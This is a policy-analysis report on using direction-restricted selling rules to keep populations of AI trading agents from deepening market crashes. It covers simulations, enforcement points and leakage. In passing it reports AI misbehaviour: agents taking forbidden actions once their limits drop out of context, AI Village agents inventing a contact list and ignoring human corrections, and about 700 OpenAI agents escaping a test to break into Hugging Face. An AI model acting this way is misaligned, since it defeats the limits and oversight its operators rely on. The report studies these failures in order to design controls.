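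Variety among the agents sometimes made the crash less severe, but not always. An equal mixture of the three models deepened the crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. But when Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, such as a retiree and a momentum trader, 400 Luna agents deepened it to 12.7%. The momentum traders sold as prices fell, which no Luna agent had done before. A customer's instructions can therefore cause an otherwise harmless model to amplify a crash.

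### Why the exchange pause did not start

The price fell after the headline even without an outside seller. The headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the price fell by almost 10%. Wang and Saxena added the LULD pause, which starts when a stock stays for 15 seconds at a band 5% below its average price over the last five minutes. The pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents.

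The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. Suppose a price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The average is then $96.80 and the band is at $91.96, just below the price. If the same drop took one minute, the average would be $99.20, and the band would stop the price at about $94.

Older research with simpler simulated traders pointed to the same weakness. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) cites conditions under which a price limit prevents large swings, involving the limit's width, its look-back period, and the speed of the fall. A limit suited to the fast traders of 2010 can miss agents that take minutes to think. A threshold measured from the previous day's close avoids this problem.

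In the outside crash, LULD paused trading twice per run on average. That reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

### The limits that worked

Two other controls removed nearly all of the agents' effect. An *order freeze* blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A *hard loss limit* capped each agent's holdings at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Both controls worked outside the language model, so neither had to wait for it to finish reasoning.

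The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions. The middle column is a smaller outside sale.

| | Headline | Smaller outside sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no limits | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| 400 agents, LULD | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| 400 agents, hard loss limit | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
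| 400 agents, freeze and loss limit | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The result held when Wang and Saxena tried 15 market settings, including faster agents, fewer buyers and larger price swings. With both limits, the fall was never more than 1.1 percentage points deeper than without agents.

The freeze was also far more sensitive than any of the stock-market rules. It took effect when the price fell by more than three times its normal one-minute variation. The simulated price moves randomly by about one cent a second, so its normal variation over a minute is at most about 8 cents, and the threshold for the freeze was at most about 23 cents on a $100 share. Rule 201 takes effect only after a fall of $10. Much of the freeze's advantage over LULD may come from this early trigger rather than from its design.

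A sensitive trigger causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because the Gemini agents traded more and moved the price themselves. A threshold of five times the normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and the limits still worked nearly as well.

The loss limit worked because it made agents stop rather than sell. Many investors use a *stop-loss*, an order that sells automatically after a set loss. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more. The freeze didn't help in the 2010-sized crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. A direction-restricted rule that exempted stop-losses would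 fail for the same reason, although owners regard these orders as protection.

With the freeze and the loss limit, the price still fell when it ought to, which bears on the objection that a rule can hold a price up. When the share's true value dropped by 8%, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Without limits, 400 agents pushed it about 10% below the new value before it recovered. The limits applied only to the AI agents, so other traders could still sell until the price matched the new value. In the simulation, however, these traders knew the true value exactly, unlike real traders.

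### Restricting agents before a run starts

Another experiment restricted agents in one direction from the start, with no threshold. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all run by the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, a depositor could stay or withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but across seven models it failed in 77% of runs.

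Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. The failure rate fell to 26%. Depositors who had not joined had an average probability of withdrawing that stayed near 20%, whereas without coalitions depositors' average probability rose toward 53%.

This is the closest evidence from language models for the second premise, that restricting one class of actions calms the whole system. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of the restriction. Members could also see how much money the coalition had locked in and could vote to tell outsiders, so this information may have calmed the remaining depositors as much as the restriction did. The effect also depended on the model. Coalitions prevented failure in every run with Claude Sonnet and GLM, where every run without coalitions had failed, but in only one of ten runs with two OpenAI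 models.

Across the experiments, 82% of runs succeeded when participants committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of this difference may arise because calmer agents are more willing to commit. Still, it suggests that a rule that waits for a large deviation may act too late, because a bank may already have sold too many assets at a loss. A compulsory rule has the advantage that it can bind every agent at once, without recruiting them one at a time.

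### What a direction-restricted rule would probably do

No published study appears to have tested a direction-restricted rule on a population of language-model agents. Wang and Saxena's order freeze comes closest, but it stops purchases as well as sales. The coalitions bar only withdrawals, but they are voluntary and have no threshold.

Dercole and Radi tested an uptick rule on traders that follow formulas. They found that the rule did less to calm price falls when traders readily changed strategy. This finding is more relevant now that Saxena and colleagues have seen frontier models change strategy in a similar way. In Dercole and Radi's model, the rule could also revive a bubble several times before it burst, because it blocked short sales whenever the price began to fall.

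The measured behaviour of language models allows a rough prediction, which depends on whether agents sell because the price is falling or for some other reason.

*Selling in response to a fall* gives a threshold time to take effect. In one run of the 2010-sized crash, the outside seller had already taken the price to about $91 when most of the agents' sales arrived and pushed it to $82. A rule that barred the agents from selling once the price fell to $95 would already have been in force, and should have kept the fall close to the 9.2% that occurred without agents. Even a threshold of 10%, like Rule 201's, would have prevented most of the additional fall. If the rule had also bound the outside seller, the price might have stopped near $95.

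*Selling on a headline* is harder to stop. Each agent decides once, within a single four-minute cycle, regardless of what the other agents sell, so there is no feedback loop to interrupt. Many agents have already sold by the time the price reaches the threshold, and a rule can only refuse the orders that haven't yet arrived. With a 5% threshold, the fall would probably end a little beyond 5% instead of at 9.6%, and a 10% threshold would often not take effect.

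The simulated agents also acted at staggered times. If all 400 had sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would have lowered the price by at least $48 before the simulation next updated it, and a threshold that a platform checks once a second would have reacted too late. An exchange that checks orders one at a time could still refuse most of them, but systems that do not check each action before it takes effect, such as a power grid, could not block simultaneous actions this way.

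An agent whose sale is refused may try again. The agents make a new decision every four minutes, so under a rule that lasted five minutes, they would attempt the same sales again if the headline was still in their feeds. A rule that lasted a day or more, as Rule 201 does, would give people time to find out whether the headline was true.

A direction-restricted rule might do better than the freeze with agents like Gemini's, which often bought after prices fell. The freeze blocks those purchases, so at best it returns the market to its state without agents. A rule that barred only sales would allow the purchases and could make the crash shallower than 9.2%. With Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, the two controls would give the same result in that crash.

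Researchers could test these predictions with existing tools. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a market simulator that runs each intervention on the same crash with the same random events, so that any difference in outcome comes from the intervention. So far it compares forcing an indebted trader to sell early with placing a large standing offer to buy. Its traders follow formulas, and a language model acts as an adviser, choosing between the two measures.

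Advisers that could first experiment on a copy of the market made better choices. In the main study, one model's average loss from choosing the wrong measure fell by 57% when it could run experiments. Adding a direction-restricted rule to such a simulator and using language models as the traders would fill the gap.

### What the simulations leave out

The agents in these markets did not know about the limits. Wang and Saxena drew the agents' decisions from a table of earlier answers to prompts that mentioned no freeze or pause. In a check with live decisions, Luna's agents produced crashes after the headline as often as predicted from the table, but they still had no rule to anticipate. The simulations therefore can't show whether agents would rush to sell before a threshold.

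There is some reason to expect AI agents to sell before the price reaches a threshold at which a rule bars sales. Gemini 3 Flash worked out what the other agents were likely to forecast and profited from it, without being told to. An agent that can do this could also work out that others will sell at $95.10 if a rule bars sales at $95. A simple test would be to tell the agents about the threshold in half of the runs and compare how they trade as the price approaches it.

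The agents also did not learn from one crash to the next. Real customers would change their instructions after a loss, and companies would replace their models, so a response measured today may be out of date within months. Most of the models tested were small, cheap or old compared with the best available in late 2026. If correlation rises with capability, newer models could act more alike than these did.

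Each trading simulation had one asset and one place to trade it. An agent that could not sell had no alternative, whereas a real one might sell a future or a similar share. The markets were also small. Wang and Saxena estimate that a market five times as deep as theirs would need about 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions.

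The most favourable assumption in Wang and Saxena's market was that other traders always bought when the price was below $100, and bought more the further it fell. But in May 2010, many buyers left when prices became hard to believe. When the researchers halved the number of these buyers, the outside crash doubled to 18.4% even without AI agents, and 400 agents deepened it to 31.6%. The freeze and the loss limit could undo the agents' part of that fall, but neither they nor a direction-restricted rule could replace the missing buyers.

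## Enforcing the rule, and how the pressure gets around it

In the simulated markets, the limits on AI agents worked well partly because the simulator applied them to every agent's order. The fifth premise is that a real platform can enforce limits almost as completely without driving the barred pressure elsewhere. The enforcer has to measure the aggregate state, identify the actions in the restricted class, judge their direction, and refuse the amplifying ones. It must do all this before the action takes effect, which in a stock market leaves a tiny fraction of a second.

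### How stock markets stop a barred short sale

Rule 201 splits this work between exchanges and brokers. A stock's home exchange determines when the price has fallen 10%, and all other venues follow it, so they can't disagree about whether the restriction is on. Judging an order's direction then means comparing its price with the best bid.

The restricted class is harder to recognise, because an order to sell 100 borrowed shares looks the same as an order to sell 100 owned ones, and the exchange has no record of what the seller owns. Brokers therefore have to mark each sell order "long" if the seller owns the shares and can deliver them on time, and "short" otherwise. When the restriction is on, the exchange checks the price of short orders and lets long ones through.

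A third mark, "short exempt", lets a short sale skip the price check. According to the SEC, a broker may use it after confirming that the order's price was above the best bid at the moment of sending. Suppose the best bid is $44.90 and a broker sends a short sale at $44.91. Without the mark, if the bid rose to $44.91 before the order arrived, the exchange would have to refuse an order that was legal when it was sent. Brokers may also use the mark for a list of exceptions, including some arbitrage, but the SEC decided against an exception for market makers.

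The exchange's own duty is also limited, since it must have written procedures "reasonably designed to prevent" barred sales but is not required to stop every one.

The exchange relies on the broker's mark, so regulators punish brokers for mismarking orders. In 2011 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, fined UBS Securities $12 million for short-selling violations that included millions of mismarked orders. In 2023 Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, agreed to pay the SEC $7 million for mismarking millions of orders over five years. It marked some short sales as long and some long sales as short, which moved orders in and out of the restricted class. The SEC traced the errors to a coding mistake in the firm's automated trading system.

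Regulators find such errors by going through records afterwards. The main record of American orders is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order across venues. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported in November that the SEC wants to take direct control of the database. A good database makes it easier to catch a firm that spreads its orders over several venues, but fining the firm years later doesn't slow a crash that lasts minutes.

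A rule covering every sale below the best bid, whoever owned the shares, would need no marks, because the exchange can already see whether an order is a sale. If the rule covered only AI agents, their orders would need a new mark, and the exchange would again have to trust whoever applied it. The broader rule is easier to enforce, but it restricts many more people.

### Three places for the check

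A platform could check an action at the point where it takes effect, at the company that runs or connects the agent, or in the agent's own instructions.

| Place | Speed | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue that executes the action | immediate, as each order arrives | every agent that uses the venue | high, since no order can skip the check |
| Company that runs or connects the agent | immediate, before the order leaves | that company's agents, on every venue they use | depends on the company's software and incentives |
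| Agent's instructions | as slow as the model's reasoning | only agents whose owners add the rule | low if the instructions can drop out of the agent's memory |

A company such as a broker can see when a customer whose share sale it has refused tries to sell a related future instead, while a venue such as a stock exchange sees only its own orders. But the broker knows nothing about other brokers' agents, so it needs someone else to measure the aggregate state.

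A 2010 SEC rule requires American brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the next year for inadequate controls. A company's own check is therefore a useful addition to the venue's check but a poor replacement for it.

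Instructions are the weakest place to enforce the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing ordinary office and computing tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. The agents always had a permitted way to finish the task. The experiment varied the pressure on the agent to finish, whether its limits were still in the text it was working from, and whether it technically could take a forbidden action.

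Limits can disappear from that text because a model can read only so much at once. During a long task, the surrounding software replaces the history with a summary of progress, which can easily leave out what the agent must not do. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible, agents took it in 55% of runs across six kinds of task, and in 62% across ten others. Restoring the limits reduced the rate to zero. Summaries that kept the limits were also safe, while those that left them out led to violations in 87% of runs.

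Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so these figures do not show how often agents lose them in normal use. The tasks also did not include trading, although Wang and Saxena used two of the five models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in their simulated crashes. A direction-restricted rule seems especially likely to drop out of a summary, because it is irrelevant to an agent's work for months and then matters for a few minutes. Restoring the limits gave a perfect result, so one easy supplement would be for a venue to restate the rule in its reply when it refuses an order.

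When the forbidden action was impossible, there were by definition no violations. This is the reason for putting a check outside the model, as Wang and Saxena did with their loss limit. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform in which every agent's action must pass through one gateway. The gateway checks, among other things, whether the user has permission, how risky the action is and whether it duplicates an earlier one. When it refuses an action, it returns a code that gives the reason and indicates whether the agent may try again. These codes would be useful during a crash, when hundreds of agents might otherwise resubmit the same sale every few minutes.

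In an assessment of their own product, Pan and Hou report that 0.5% of executions involved a risky action that nobody had reviewed. Their gateway can block an action only if the action has no other route to the outside. It also checks each action against one user's permissions, so it would need live information about the whole population's effect to apply a direction-restricted rule.

People are too slow to make these checks one by one. If 10,000 agents each send an order and a reviewer spends a minute on each, the review takes about 167 hours. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start approving requests by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, leaving low-risk and reversible actions to automatic rules, and slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers notice. For a direction-restricted rule, people could set the threshold in advance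 and keep the power to switch the rule off, while software refuses orders that break it.

### Who answers for an agent's orders

Brokers have so far avoided responsibility for the agents that customers connect. The brokerages Public and SoFi now let AI agents trade for customers, as Robinhood does, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. Foster and Sherman (2026), writing with five other House Democrats, pointed out in a letter of 23 June to SEC chairman Paul Atkins that brokers' disclosures deny controlling or supervising such agents. They asked whether connecting an outside agent changes a broker's legal duties, and what liability the agent's developer has.

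Two of Foster and Sherman's 13 questions directly concern runaway falls. They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents trained on similar data will herd, and they asked about the risk of agents acting on false, outdated or manipulated information. They also asked whether the SEC had required guardrails such as position limits, order-size limits and approval of trades, all of which work one account at a time.

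They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a blog post dated 13 August, found no public reply. It attributes the silence to the letter coming from members of the minority party, whose requests an agency can ignore.

Atkins had taken the general position in May that AI needs no entirely new set of rules, and that the new danger is how fast errors could spread through the financial system, according to *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) cited the SEC's treatment of electronic trading in the 1990s as a good precedent. The agency had let new trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier ones for exchanges.

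Atkins also said that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. As the blog post points out, that principle is clear when a broker builds the agent but much less clear when the broker provides only the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two.

FINRA has described the problem without proposing a rule for it. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* draws on conversations with brokers about their use of agents. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists risks, including that agents may exceed their intended authority.

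A direction-restricted rule could avoid much of this dispute. Rule 201 makes the venue responsible for stopping a barred order, no matter who wrote the software that sent it. Regulators could do the same for agents' orders and leave the question of who pays for a customer's losses to be settled separately.

### Where barred selling goes

Some sellers blocked by a restriction will look for another way to sell. Much of this is ordinary rerouting. Brokers use software that tries one venue after another, and an AI agent told to reduce its owner's exposure to a company may respond to a refused sale by choosing the next best method. Some of it is *deliberate evasion*, which means arranging a trade so that it falls outside the rule's definition. Fines can deter evasion but have little effect on rerouting, which breaks no rule. The price falls equally far in either case, so a designer has to plan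 for both.

The simplest way around such a rule is to use another venue, as some short sellers evidently did under the old bid test on Nasdaq stocks. Rule 201 closed that route by covering all American trading venues.

*Options* are a less direct substitute. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share falls. The dealer who sells the put takes the opposite risk and usually sells some shares to offset it. For example, if a put on 1,000 shares gains $400 when the share drops by $1, the dealer sells 400 shares, so 40% of the selling the rule was meant to stop still reaches the stock market through the dealer. Because Rule 201 has no exception for market makers, a dealer who hedges by selling short also has to offer the shares above the best bid and wait for a buyer.

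The short-selling ban of September 2008 tested how well options substitute for short selling, because it let options dealers keep selling short to hedge. *Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity* (Battalio and Schultz, 2011) found that options on the banned stocks became much more expensive to trade. The share prices implied by options also dropped below the actual share prices, so anyone selling through options got a worse price. *Do Option Markets Undo Restrictions on Short Sales?* (Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren, 2012) found that trading in these options fell relative to options on other stocks, so most of the barred selling apparently did not move to options. But the ban was sudden and came during a banking crisis, and dealers may be more willing to sell puts under a milder rule they have had years to prepare for.

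Futures are cheap and easy to sell, so they are probably the more important substitute for traders who want to sell the market as a whole. Futures volatility did not decrease while Rule 80A was in effect, which is consistent with selling pressure staying in that market.

*Relabelling* exploits the definition of the restricted class. Under the uptick rule, some traders bought shares together with put options on the same shares. The puts cancelled nearly all the risk of owning the shares, but the traders could sell the shares as owners, without waiting for an uptick. In 2003 the SEC issued guidance on these "married puts", warning that some of the sellers did not count as owners. Rule 80A had a similar weakness, because it defined arbitrage by the trader's purpose.

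AI agents already have some of these alternatives. Finder reports that Robinhood added options to its agent accounts soon after the launch in May, and confirmed on 1 July that cryptocurrencies would follow. A broker could limit displacement within an account by converting each order into its equivalent in shares. It would then treat the put in the example as a sale of 400 shares and refuse it while the rule was in effect.

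Barred agents could also act through other agents. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permission to do something at the request of an agent that lacks that permission. Language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a request. The remedy is to check authority at every step and never let an agent pass on more authority than it has. A rule that bars an agent from selling should also bar other agents from selling on its behalf.

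### How much leakage a rule can survive

A rule that leaks can still end a runaway fall if its coverage, minus the leak, stays above the critical level. The table shows roughly how much of the barred selling can leak before the rule fails.

| Share of the response the rule bars | Largest leak at a gain of 1.3 | Largest leak at a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | fails without any leak |
| 40% | 42% | fails without any leak |
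| 60% | 62% | 17% |
| 80% | 71% | 38% |
| 100% | 77% | 50% |

At a gain of 1.3, a rule that bars 60% of the response works even if more than half of the barred selling happens by another route, but a rule that bars 30% works only if little of it does.

These limits show only whether a fall ends, and near them the fall is very large before it stops. If the rule bars 60% and half of that leaks, coverage is 30%, the gain drops to 0.91, and the fall in the earlier example stops at about −28. If only a fifth leaks, coverage is 48% and the fall stops at about −11. Reducing leakage is therefore worthwhile even when the rule would stop the fall anyway.

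Rerouting also takes time and money, and some sellers give up. The calculation includes only selling that gets through, so the rule can help even when sellers could use a substitute. But selling that moves to a market with fewer buyers can do more damage there, because the same number of sales pushes the price down further, and agents that watch both prices may react to the larger fall.

### Agents outside exchanges

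A stock exchange has a single entry point for orders and an official price. Reid and colleagues sort the settings in which AI agents interact into three tiers by how much common governance each has. The table applies these tiers to a direction-restricted rule.

| Setting | Who can measure the state | Who can refuse an action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | the organisation | the organisation | keeping permissions and records accurate |
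| Several organisations share a platform under agreed rules | the platform's operator | the operator | getting members to agree on the rule |
| Agents meet on the open internet | nobody has the whole picture | each website, for itself | no common measure or reliable identity |

The shared platform is most like an exchange because its operator can run identity checks and monitor the whole population of agents. On the open internet, even measuring the state can be impossible. Suppose many agents start hoarding a scarce computer part through fifty online shops. Each shop sees its own orders double, but it can't tell whether total demand has doubled or customers have switched from its rivals.

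Asking the agents to report the state would be risky. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to find the list, created an empty file with its name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while people kept telling them there was no list. A false report that a threshold has been crossed could spread in the same way, so the measurement should come from a source the agents can't edit.

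*Identity* matters most when a rule applies only to certain agents or owners. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An enforcer that can't tell which agents or owners a rule covers may likewise have to stop every agent.

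A gate can refuse a harmful action without knowing who is behind it. In July, according to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This order would suit a direction-restricted rule, since a gate could refuse the action at once and the source could be identified later for fines or repairs.

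Agent identifiers are meant to speed up the second step. Reid and colleagues recommend a permanent identifier for each running copy of an agent, since thousands of copies can share one model. Each identifier would be linked to a named owner who answers for that copy's behaviour. Agents should not share login details with each other or borrow their owners'. Reid and colleagues say existing standards are mature enough to do this inside one organisation. The permanent identities in Tomašev and colleagues' proposed market would extend the idea to agents from different organisations.

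An agent's link to its owner matters more than its identifier, because software is easy to copy. If a platform lets each agent sell 100 units a minute, an owner with 50 agents can sell 5,000. A per-owner limit stays the same however many agents the owner creates.

Other controls from the Australian report limit the population directly. Platforms can cap how many helper agents run at once and how much computing they use, give each a time limit, and make sure shutting down an agent also shuts down its helpers. In the simple model, a cap of 700 agents keeps the gain at 0.91 without any threshold. But a cap inside one organisation doesn't limit the total across all organisations.

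Reid and colleagues point out that even with good identifiers, investigators may be unable to trace a harm to any single agent. A direction-restricted rule can work without anyone having to determine who caused the fall.

The law offers little support so far. Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements that a system can be stopped. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again, and a direction-restricted rule needs the same kind of restart terms as its release condition. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. This proposal covers complete stops, but the same control points could be used to block actions in only one direction.

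### Setting off the rule on purpose

Someone who benefits from the restriction may try to trigger it. Suppose a share is worth $100, the threshold is $95, and there are bids for only 200 shares between those prices, spread evenly. Selling 200 shares brings in an average of $97.50 each, so pushing the price to the threshold costs about $500. If the rule then bars everyone from selling below the best bid, a trader who has bet on a higher price by the afternoon may find the $500 worth paying. With bids for 200,000 shares, the same move would cost $500,000. Thinly traded shares are therefore the easiest to manipulate, and they are also the most likely to fall by accident.

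A threshold based on offers is cheaper to trigger than one based on completed trades, because anyone can post an offer and cancel it without paying. The reference level also needs protection. If someone pushes yesterday's closing price up by 3%, today's threshold also rises by about 3%, and a smaller fall will reach it.

A platform could also require the price to stay beyond the threshold for a while before applying the rule, but a real fall continues during the wait. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.3 and 50% coverage, the fall ends at −10.3 if the rule takes effect immediately and at −19.7 if the platform waits for two more moves. Requiring sales from several different owners would add less delay when many agents are selling at once, but it works only if the platform can tell whether ten agents belong to ten owners or to one.

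The same trick could work on a server. An agent could fill the queue with its own requests until the rule bars new ones, and the server would then process that agent's work while everyone else waited. A limit on each owner's share of the queue would prevent this, again provided that identities are reliable.

A false trigger does less damage under a direction-restricted rule than under a halt, because dampening actions can continue. The harm to barred sellers grows with the length of the restriction. If the restriction lasts until the end of the next day, as under Rule 201, the $500 in the example buys more than a day of restricted selling. Ending the restriction once the price has stayed near the reference level for, say, ten minutes would make manipulation less rewarding, but would also leave people less time to check whether an alarming headline was true.
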